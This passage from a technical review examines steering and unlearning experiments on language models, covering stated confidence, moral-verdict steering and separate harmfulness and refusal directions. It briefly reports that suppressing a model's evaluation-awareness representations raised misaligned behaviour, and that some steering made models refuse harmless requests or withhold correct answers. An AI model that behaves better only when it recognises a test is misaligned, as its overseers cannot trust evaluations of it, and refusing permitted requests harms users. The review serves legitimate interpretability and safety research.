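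The intervention works less well when prompts are reworded. Stoehr and colleagues score it by the average number of logits by which the intended token falls short, added over the two directions, so zero means every prompt flips both ways. In GPT-2 Small, the scalars scored −0.99 on the training prompts, −1.57 on new prompts with the same template and −2.66 on prompts with a different template. Steering vectors scored −0.06, −0.12 and −2.16. Stoehr and colleagues consider the vectors' result on the different template surprisingly strong, but an average shortfall of over two logits suggests that many prompts did not flip.

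The scalars seem to select between information stored in training and information given in the prompt. Both answers are available to the model, so a flip to "Paris" doesn't show that it has lost "Berlin". Reversing the sign of $\beta$ is meant to bring "Berlin" back.

### Muting a fact and removing it

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) has some of the stronger tests. It compares two ways of choosing which parts of a model to edit so that it forgets or changes a fact. Output-based methods (causal tracing and attribution patching) choose components by their effect on the answer. The other approach chooses the MLPs where the model looks up the fact. In Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, probes for an athlete's sport became much more accurate between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so Guo and colleagues edited the MLPs in those layers. Attribution patching gave its highest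 scores to later MLPs.

They edited the models by training the weights of the chosen components. Both approaches had about the same number of trainable weights. One task was to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The table gives accuracy on a direct prompt ("plays the sport of") and on multiple-choice questions about the same athletes.

| Edited components | Direct prompt | Multiple choice |
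|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% |

The edit based on attribution patching worked perfectly on the direct prompt, but on multiple choice the edited model did nearly as well as one whose random edit had hardly worked. It no longer output "basketball" in one kind of sentence but could still identify the right answer. The model with edited lookup MLPs scored 11.0% on multiple choice, below the 25% expected from guessing, so that edit may have suppressed the right answer as well as removing the fact.

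Guo and colleagues then tested whether the model could recover the original facts. They had edited it to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They briefly retrained it on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, as much as 63% of the original answers returned, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. With only three sports, a model that had lost the facts and guessed would get about a third right. Consistent with this result, probes could still detect the original sport in the early layers almost perfectly after output-based edits.

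This is an exception to Hase and colleagues' finding that locating a fact doesn't help to edit it, so the kind of location matters. But the advantage of the lookup MLPs is less clear in some tests. In the retraining test, editing the whole model, all MLPs or random components was competitive. On CounterFact, a dataset of more varied facts, no method allowed more than 7% of the answers to return, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

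Failure to recover knowledge through retraining is also weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because recovery depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies models trained to forget the contents of TOFU, an unlearning benchmark. After one unlearning method, many steps of training on harmless text about the same topic did not bring back the forgotten keywords, but a few steps on harmless text with similar syntax did. The 20% that Guo and colleagues measured may therefore underestimate how much remained.

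The study by Guo and colleagues supports a general warning about ranking components by their effect on the output, because the components that most affect an answer may express a fact that is stored elsewhere. It does not show that those components regulate confidence, because reducing accuracy on the direct prompt to zero requires changing the top answer, which pure rescaling cannot do. Guo and colleagues also retrained whole MLPs and attention heads, each of which may contain every kind of component, and retraining can give a neuron a new function. Researchers could test the fourth premise by scaling identified calibration neurons and then running the same multiple-choice and retraining tests.

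### The fourth premise for each kind of component

At ordinary activations, entropy neurons change token confidence with almost no effect on knowledge. Replacing their activations with their averages changed the source of at most 1% of greedy answers, even on prompts designed to create a conflict. Amplifying them strongly changes more than confidence, at least in Llama 3 8B. In sampled text, a change in confidence alone can lead to different answers, because it changes how often the model departs from its top choices.

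Scaling a token frequency neuron can push a common wrong answer above a rare right one, so it can change knowledge if knowledge means giving the right top answer. If knowledge means having the fact available, scaling probably leaves it unchanged, because the neuron applies the same shift whatever the question. How often this reordering happens on factual questions is unknown.

The premise does not cover token-promoting components and would be false for them, because scaling them can change the top answer, as with the "say a capital" neuron in Llama. But the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that a changed answer to one prompt is poor evidence of lost knowledge, so each case should also be tested with at least a paraphrased prompt and a forced-choice question.

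Scaling semantic features comes closest to changing what knowledge a model can use. Suppressing the Texas neurons changed which state's capital the model named, so the effect carried over into a further inference. The entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B affected many facts about one person and few about anyone else. However, scaling activations can only block a fact temporarily, not remove it, because the weights stay the same and setting the scaling factor back to 1 restores the original model exactly.

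## Where stated confidence comes from

The argument's fourth premise concerns how much a model hedges. A model can hedge by spreading its probability over many possible next tokens, which is low token confidence, or by writing "I am not sure" or "60%", which is low stated confidence. Entropy neurons change token confidence, but research on stated confidence mostly points to other parts of the model.

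### Two meanings of hedging

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, point out that a model's log probabilities express uncertainty about tokens, which are ways of phrasing a claim, and not about the claim itself. One of their test questions, "Name any prime number below 208", has 46 correct answers. A model that divided its probability equally among them would give each only about 2%, yet it could rightly say it was 100% sure of its answer.

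Conversely, a model can have high token confidence while expressing doubt. For example, it might begin its reply to a hard question with "Perhaps" and give that token a probability of 0.98. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, recorded a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it which TV creatures ate Blue String Pudding (the Clangers did) and sampled ten replies, all of which were versions of "I don't have information about that". They measure uncertainty about meaning by grouping sampled replies that mean the same and taking the entropy over the groups. Here the entropy was zero because all ten replies meant the same.

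A stated percentage is also a token with its own probability. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state their confidence accurately, computes these probabilities by applying softmax only to the logits of the tokens for 0 to 100.

Flattening this distribution doesn't necessarily lower the stated confidence. Suppose a model chooses between "90", "60" and "30", with logits of 4, 2 and 1. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the residual stream, the most likely reply is still "90", but the average of many sampled replies falls from 84 to 75. If the logits for "90" and "30" are swapped, the same neuron raises the average from 36 to 45. The neuron pulls the average towards the middle of the options, so it can raise the stated confidence when that confidence would otherwise be low.

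Entropy neurons are in the final layer, so their activity while the model writes its answer can affect the confidence it states afterwards only by changing which answer tokens it writes.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model computes its stated confidence and what information it uses. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. They repeated the main experiments on mathematics and MMLU questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B.

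The prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer, a newline, and a request for one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and it ends with "Confidence:". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the newline after the answer cannot depend on the request for a rating. If those activations control the rating, the model must have assessed the answer before the request appeared.

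The activations at the newline partly control the rating. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages, the stated confidence fell to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activation at the newline in layer 25 alone recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. When they swapped newline activations between questions, an activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had less effect, so the newline carries information about confidence as well as about the content of the answer.

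To trace the route, they stopped some positions from attending to others. They did this with a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers where blocking had most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to question and answer | about 10%, as in the control | none |
| Final colon to newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline to answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

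Information about confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the newline, and from there to the final colon, where the model produces the rating. It also takes other routes. In the longer prompt, stopping the colon from reading the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or so tokens in between. Stopping every later position from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings. Letting only the newline read it reduced this to 40%, so a good deal of the information must bypass the newline.

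Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence only reflects token probabilities. Six summaries of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, including their mean and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in ratings. The newline's activations in layer 40 explained a further 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, had no effect on the rating. They conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

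There is good evidence that the stated rating reflects more than token probabilities. It is less clear whether the rest is a better evaluation, because average log probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the rating did (0.75 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 38% also comes from layer 40, after the layers in which the colon mainly reads from the newline, so the rating may not use all of it.

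### Ranking components by their effect on stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, applied gradient attribution to stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, both chat versions, on PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen, three sets of factual questions, which makes six settings. The model answers a question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 99. Their attribution target is the average logit of some high numbers minus the average logit of some low ones:

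$$m = \frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal H} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal L|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal L} z_c,$$

where $\mathcal H$ contains 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, $\mathcal L$ contains 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$. For the baseline, they took questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the right one. They kept the cases where this sharply lowered the target, and scored whole MLPs and attention heads with integrated gradients.

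In Qwen, which has 36 layers, almost all the top ten components were MLPs in layers 24 to 35. Llama's top ten included attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several late MLPs, but also some of the earliest MLPs. On PopQA, the MLPs in layers 0, 1 and 2 ranked second, seventh and eighth. On NQOpen, those in layers 0, 4 and 3 ranked second, fourth and eighth.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the output of each top component, one at a time, with its output on the matched prompt. Replacing the outputs of these early MLPs had no effect on the target in either dataset. So three of the ten highest-ranked components on each list failed a causal test, although integrated gradients are supposed to be more reliable than a single gradient. The later components passed, and Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that middle-to-late layers cause the inflated confidence in both models.

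However, the test changed the components only at the last position of the prompt. The last token is the same in both prompts, and an early MLP can have received little information from other positions, so its output there should hardly differ. The prompts differ at the answer's tokens. If the attribution scores included those positions, as is usual with this method, the early MLPs may rank highly because they process the answer. Zhao and colleagues call them relays, which fits this explanation. Replacing the early MLPs' outputs at the answer's tokens would show whether the ranking was wrong or the ablation was in the wrong place.

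The scores also overlap, as they did in the Dallas circuit. In Qwen on PopQA, the separate effects of the top ten components add up to 20.3, but ablating all ten together lowers the target by only 8.5.

Some of the ranking may come from calibration components. Qwen's last MLP ranks first or second on all three datasets, and researchers have found entropy neurons in the last MLP of other models. In Qwen on PopQA, the target starts at about 10 logits, so a neuron that made the residual stream 10% longer would lower the target by 0.9 without changing which number is most likely. Zhao and colleagues scored whole MLPs, so they could not distinguish this effect from a change in the model's assessment of its answer.

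Rescaling can't explain everything, because intervening on the top ten components greatly changed the stated numbers. The best setting on PopQA reduced the ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama. The numbers didn't necessarily become more informative, though. Depending on Llama's accuracy, the intervention may only have made it give a similar low number every time. The mean squared error of its stated confidence was 0.161 after the intervention, and a model that is right on 20% of questions and always outputs "20" would have an ECE of zero and a mean squared error of 0.16.

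### Confidence in a wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen by replacing its wrong answers with three kinds of alternative. When the model had said that Henry Feilden was an architect, for example, the replacements were the correct answer ("politician"), another plausible but wrong answer ("priest") and an absurd one ("board game"). On average, the correct answers lowered the target by 8.5 logits, the plausible wrong ones by 7.7 and the absurd ones by 8.7. Zhao and colleagues infer that the components respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

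This result is hard to interpret because the model was confident and wrong on all the questions used. If its stored information supports "architect", an assessment based on that information should also give "politician" a low rating. The result is therefore compatible with the model really evaluating the answer, but using false information. Trying the same replacements on questions the model answers correctly would help to tell the two explanations apart.

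Zhao and colleagues also ranked components for the same questions using the logit of the answer as the target. Only three of the top ten were also in the top ten for stated confidence. Evidently, the components that most affect an answer are mostly different from those that most affect the model's stated confidence in it.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this separation in the residual streams of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find a direction for accuracy, they had each model answer each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers. To find a direction for stated confidence, they gave the model a problem, asked it only to rate its chance of solving it, and trained another probe to predict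 the rating.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The accuracy and confidence directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

A cosine close to zero is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. The probes also came from different prompts. Miao and Ungar therefore ran stricter checks, using ten directions for each quantity and matched activations. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the stated-confidence probe with 96–99% of its explanatory power, while removing the ten stated-confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72–96%. Accuracy and stated confidence seem to be mostly separate, with some overlap in certain layers.

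The relationship also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions by subtracting the average activation for low confidence from the average for high confidence, and doing the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to reasoning interfering with the rating. But the model had to give its rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning.

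Adding the stated-confidence direction to the residual stream moved the ratings both up and down. On mathematics problems, Llama's average rating went from 45 to as low as 18 and as high as 86. The interventions were large, up to three quarters of the stream's typical length, whereas Kumaran and colleagues' main steering experiments used 6–15%. The model was also only rating its confidence during these interventions, so they could not make its answers less accurate. When the model solved the problem in the same reply, stronger steering did reduce its accuracy.

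Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how much to steer each rating. On mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral. The models therefore contain information about their own accuracy that their ratings don't fully reflect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports the same for forecasting questions, where probes recover a well-calibrated estimate that the stated probability distorts.

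### What steering did to hedges and answers

Ji and colleagues steered hedging in ordinary sentences instead of numerical ratings. Another language model scored how much doubt each answer expressed. They subtracted the average activation on questions answered assertively from the average on questions answered doubtfully. They added the resulting direction to the stream when they detected a likely false answer. How strongly they added it depended on how far the model's uncertainty about meaning exceeded the uncertainty its words expressed. The table shows the percentage of replies of each kind before and after steering, averaged over three sets of factual questions.

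| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged | Refusal | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 0 → 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 0 → 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 0 → 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 0 → 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

The models became less likely to make confident false claims, but no more likely to be right. In Llama 3.1 8B, about two thirds of the improvement came from withholding wrong answers and one third from hedging them. Some right answers also turned into refusals.

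In one example, the model was asked which river bounds Manhattan along with the Hudson and the East River, and it correctly named the Harlem River. With moderate steering, it expressed uncertainty but still named the Harlem River. At twice that strength, it replied that it could not verify the name. The model had already given the correct answer, so this refusal is not evidence that steering had removed the answer from the model.

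Part of the improvement does not depend on which direction is used. On TriviaQA, random vectors lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident false answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, close to the 19.0% achieved with the hedging direction. On NQ-Open, the hedging direction lowered the rate from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors lowered it only to 35.2%.

### Is stated confidence a semantic feature?

The activations that Kumaran and colleagues found at the newline nearly pass the test for a semantic feature. Although the next token is the same for every question, the activations vary with the later rating, and moving them to another question shifts its rating. They seem to track the model's estimate of how well the answer fits the question, which is a judgement about content even when it is wrong.

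The case is weaker for models whose ratings hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models, found that in five of them stated confidence either did not predict correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Such ratings may mostly reflect a general tendency to express high confidence.

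*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) suggests that confidence is the default, and that a model sounds overconfident whenever its features for doubt are too weak. It found that a small group of features specific to uncertainty contributes most of the support for a token that expresses doubt. Features specific to certainty contribute almost nothing to the token that expresses certainty, which is supported instead by many features that are active in both cases. The features for doubt could be semantic even if there is no matching feature for certainty.

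It therefore helps to distinguish a model's assessment of its answer from the words it uses to report that assessment. The assessment is more likely to be a semantic feature. Where the model writes its rating, a component that favours "90" over "20" is a token-promoting component, whether or not it draws on the assessment. Training can also affect the two differently. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, changes a model's internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive its language is.

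Such an assessment doesn't fit neatly into a two-way division between calibration and meaning. It concerns confidence and is active across topics, since Miao and Ungar's direction, derived from mathematics problems, also shifted ratings on trivia questions. Both facts suggest a calibration component, but it doesn't work by flattening the distribution over the next token. To classify a component that seems to be about confidence, researchers need to measure its effect on the spread of the answer's tokens and its effect on the stated rating separately.

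The fourth premise needs to specify whether "hedging" means lower token confidence or lower stated confidence. Scaling an entropy neuron changes token confidence but may leave "90" as the most likely rating. Steering along a stated-confidence direction can change the rating from "90" to "20" after the model has written its answer. A gradient ranking for the probability of the token "90" could place both the neuron and the direction near the top.

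## What steering experiments can show about safety

Claims that steering has made a model safer usually rest on the same reasoning. Researchers rank components or compute a direction, scale or shift the components or direction, find that a behaviour score changes, and conclude that the model's values, honesty or judgement changed. That conclusion can be wrong even if every earlier step is sound, because a change in token confidence or a preference for one answer word can change many of the same scores.

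AI companies already use this kind of inference in safety assessments. The forum post *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes Anthropic's system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) and found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, such as cooperation with harmful system prompts. This could mean that the model behaves better partly because it recognises tests, or that suppressing almost any strong direction would have made it behave somewhat worse.

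### Scores that confidence can move

Suppose a test asks a model to complete "Lying to save lives is morally" and scores the logit of "acceptable" minus the logit of "wrong". If this margin is $m$ and a component multiplies all logits by $c$, the margin changes by

$$\Delta = (c - 1)\,m.$$

A flattening component has $c < 1$, so it moves every margin towards zero. This looks like a more permissive stance on questions where the model leans towards "wrong", and a stricter one where it leans towards "acceptable". The average shift over a test set therefore depends mainly on which verdicts the model gave before steering, even though steering changes none of them.

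| Score | Can rescaling all logits move it? | Can a preference for one answer word move it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the safe answer | Yes | Yes |
| Logit margin between safe and unsafe answers | Yes, but not past zero | Yes |
| Share of prompts where the safe word is the top answer | No | Yes |
| Which of two long answers is more probable | Yes | Yes |
| Another model's rating of sampled text | Yes, through sampling | Yes, if the first word sets the course of the reply |

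Scoring by the top answer removes the problem of confidence but not the problem of word preference.

### Steering moral verdicts in Llama 3

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tried to shift the moral verdicts of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used 284 pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". For each pair, they took the difference between the two prompts' MLP outputs at the last token and added a multiple of it to the MLP outputs in ten layers, from the first to the last. They then measured how far this moved the next-token margin between permissive words ("right", "acceptable", "justified") and restrictive ones ("wrong", "unacceptable", "unjustified").

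A pair counted as a success if its margin moved in the expected direction by more than 0.078 logits, the 95th percentile of shifts on neutral prompts such as "The weather today is". At the best steering strength, 57 of the 284 pairs (20.1%) succeeded. A shift as small as 0.078 logits would turn even odds between "acceptable" and "wrong" into 52 to 48. If the margin were 2 logits, shortening the residual stream by about 4% would produce the same shift.

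Liga and Yu set the sign of each vector by applying it once and reversing it if the margin moved the wrong way. With the signs set this way, the margin moved in the permissive direction for 278 pairs and in the restrictive direction for only six. But a small change along a vector $v$ moves the margin by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the margin's gradient and $\alpha$ is the strength, so one of the two signs raises the margin for almost any vector, including a random one. Making $\alpha$ negative then lowers it, so a random vector would also produce the reversibility that Liga and Yu report.

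They also changed only a few entries of the MLP's vector in layers 28 and 31, choosing the entries that differed most between the two prompts. (They call these entries neurons, but the entries are not units of the MLP's hidden layer.) With five entries, all 284 pairs "flipped", and all flipped back when the sign of $\alpha$ changed. A flip here evidently means a shift above this experiment's threshold of 0.039 logits, and a shift of that size would turn even odds into 51 to 49. It cannot mean a changed verdict, because 253 of the pairs already had a permissive verdict before steering.

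Steering may have changed some verdicts. The paper also reports that permissive verdicts rose from 253 to 278 after steering, although elsewhere it defines the count of 278 by the direction of the shift. If at least 25 verdicts did change, rescaling cannot explain it, but a slight preference for permissive words could, wherever the two answers were already close.

To check for side effects, Liga and Yu compared the model's text on neutral prompts with and without steering, and it matched in all 852 comparisons. But they used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so steering that changed only the model's confidence would also have passed. They acknowledge that they chose the best steering strength on the same pairs they report, and they leave tests with random directions to future work.

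One could test whether steering changed the model's judgement or its preference for a word by applying the same steering to a question reworded so that the two changes would lead to different answers.

| Prompt | If the judgement became more permissive | If the model only came to prefer "acceptable" | If the distribution only became flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lying to save lives is morally" | "acceptable" gains on "wrong" | "acceptable" gains on "wrong" | the trailing word gains |
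| "Is it wrong to lie to save lives?" | "No" gains on "Yes" | little change | the trailing word gains |
| "It is a mistake to call lying to save lives morally" | "wrong" gains on "acceptable" | "acceptable" gains on "wrong" | the trailing word gains |

The third prompt is the most useful because the first two explanations predict opposite shifts on it. Liga and Yu's results fit either of the first two explanations, but not a distribution that became flatter on every prompt, because permissive words already led in 253 pairs and gained further in at least 247 of them. However, the probe set the signs separately for each pair, so vectors that only changed confidence could have sharpened the distribution where permissive words led and flattened it where restrictive words led.

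### Following the meaning or the answer letter

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on social norms. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They computed a steering vector by contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the difference in activations between two kinds of examples and adds the result to the residual stream. During this computation, the letter A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which label.

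The table shows how much steering changed the log likelihoods, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B, C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
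| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The vector seems to change what the model classifies as normal when tested with the original letters. When new letters replace them, the vector still mostly affects the old ones. It therefore promotes specific tokens rather than changing confidence, because rescaling confidence would favour whichever letter the model already preferred.

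The effect came mainly from later layers. Halfway through the models, steering followed the meaning slightly more than the letter, but at 75% and 87.5% of the depth it followed the letter in all four. Gao and colleagues also took the gradients of the logit differences between letters and found the few directions that account for most of these gradients. The part of the steering vector along these directions had only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. Steering along the average gradient produced about twice the letter effect of the original vector. This is partly by design, since the gradient's target was a difference between letters, but it shows that a gradient towards answer tokens can find directions that change which letter the model picks.

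The pattern has exceptions. When Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and their symbols, Qwen2.5 7B followed the meaning more than the letter. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the models on average also followed the meaning more. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already reported that, for some concepts, spurious biases contribute substantially to how well steering appears to work.

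Multiple-choice results can also fail to carry over to open-ended answers. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors for Llama 2, using three language models to grade the open-ended replies and checking the grades against human scores. The refusal vector gave a large gain on lettered questions but did not increase open-ended refusals. The sycophancy vector did the opposite. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that steering for sycophancy worked in both directions in open-ended text, moving the average score from a baseline of 2.29 down to 1.35 or up to 2.77. Steering for hallucination raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08 in either direction. Because this effect didn't depend on the sign of the vector, it looks more like general disturbance than control over honesty.

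### Steering guided by gradients

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use gradient attribution to build steering vectors, but they rank the tokens of the input, not the model's components. Their target is the log probability of a preferred answer minus that of a dispreferred one:

$$f(x) = \log P(y_{\mathrm{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\mathrm{neg}} \mid x).$$

For each of 50 examples, the method uses integrated gradients to find the three input tokens that most raise $f$ and the three that most lower it. It masks each group in turn and records how the last token's activations change in every layer. Each layer's steering vector is the main direction of change for the first group minus that for the second. The method adds this vector at every position and then rescales each activation to its original length.

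| Benchmark (accuracy) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 34.2% → 47.4% | 51.4% → 59.9% |
| Toxigen (toxic language) | 51.2% → 61.0% | 55.0% → 62.1% |
| FaithEval (faithfulness to a given text) | 68.0% → 70.9% | 59.9% → 64.8% |

The method lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, only from 69.27% to 69.15%, whereas CAA lowered it to 51.49%. The method also reduced the hallucination rate of LLaVA 1.6 7B, a model that answers questions about images, from 0.624 to 0.514.

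The gain comes partly from the choice of tokens and partly from the rest of the procedure. With randomly chosen tokens, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA still rose to 38.5%, a gain about a third as large as the full improvement.

Steering can change a model's confidence even when the activation is restored to its original length. A steering vector in the unembedding's near-null space takes up part of that fixed length and so shrinks the logits, as an entropy neuron does. This could affect results on SPA-VL, a visual safety benchmark on which LLaVA rose from 40.2% to 48.4%. SPA-VL measures how often the model assigns a higher likelihood to a preferred response than to a rejected one, and rescaling the logits can change which is more likely when the responses are long. Llama's open-ended answers to TruthfulQA are better evidence. The share that were closer in wording to a correct reference than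 to an incorrect one rose from 38.2% to 47.9%.

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked SAE latents in a middle layer by their effect on the log loss of a whole completion. They sampled two completions of the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable, and took the difference between their scores. For a latent with direction $d$, this is

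$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_t\,\Big[(\nabla_{a_t} L_{\mathrm{good}} - \nabla_{a_t} L_{\mathrm{bad}})\cdot d\Big]\Big[(a_t - \bar a)\cdot d\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $L$ is the loss on each completion. The activations come from the prompt, so they are identical for both completions, and only the gradients differ. Latents that make both completions equally likely or unlikely cancel. This should remove much of what the two have in common, such as the topic and the general form of a reply.

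Other differences between the two completions remain, including tone and length. The effect of confidence cancels only if both completions are about equally predictable. If misaligned completions tend to contain less likely tokens, a latent that leads later layers to flatten the output distribution will raise their probability relative to the other completions, and so score highly. Averaging over many pairs won't remove a difference that has the same direction in most of them.

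Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore also steered with each of the top 100 latents, sampled new text and had GPT-5 grade it. In one experiment, the model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. In the other, the model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both, many of the latents changed the behaviour more than random latents typically did. They also did better than latents chosen for differences in activity between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

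The same latent came first in both rankings. Steering an aligned model with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. It promotes tokens such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the resulting text is aggressive, often with violent rhetoric. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Although the target was a log loss, this is clearly not a calibration component. However, the method could hardly have found final-layer entropy neurons, because it scored only a middle layer. It is also unclear whether the latent changes the model's values or only its tone, since a grader may reasonably mark incendiary text as misaligned. Asking the steered model to assess a harmful plan in one neutral word would help distinguish the two.

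### Layers that carry steerable concepts

If late layers mostly turn a judgement into words, steering aimed at the judgement should work better in earlier layers. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) offer some support for this in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They studied 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. They put an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before a prompt and measured, in each layer, how often attention from later tokens to the instruction was unusually high.

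In Llama 3.1 8B, these scores were highest in layers 5 to 20 and almost zero in the last few. Liga and Yu's experiment on single entries used layers 28 and 31 of a model with the same number of layers. The scores also helped to predict where steering would work, because vectors in high-scoring layers steered many more concepts than vectors in low-scoring ones.

However, the score measures where the model reads an instruction, which may not be where it represents the concept. The high-scoring layers also differ in larger models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score peaked a second time in layers 65 to 75 of 80 for some kinds of concept, and in the larger Qwen2.5 models, the high-scoring layers were near the end. A late layer therefore doesn't prove word preference, though it is a reason to test for it.

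Failed steering is also weak evidence, because success can depend on which token is used to compute the vectors. Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer 74.5% of fears in Llama 3.1 8B when they computed the vectors at one token of the prompt's closing template, but only 9.3% when they used the next token.

### Judging harm and refusing

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that a model's judgement can differ from what it expresses. (A different group studied stated confidence in Qwen and Llama.) Chat models usually refuse requests that they represent as harmful, so it is hard to distinguish the judgement of harm from the refusal by looking at refusals.

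"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing tokens. At the first position, harmful instructions clustered together even when the model went on to accept them. At the second, instructions clustered by whether the model refused. The first position gave a direction for harmfulness, and the second gave a direction for refusal. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal score alone could not distinguish the two.

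Zhao, Huang and colleagues then added a question to the end of harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. They told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the model now had to use a word of agreement to judge a prompt harmful. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

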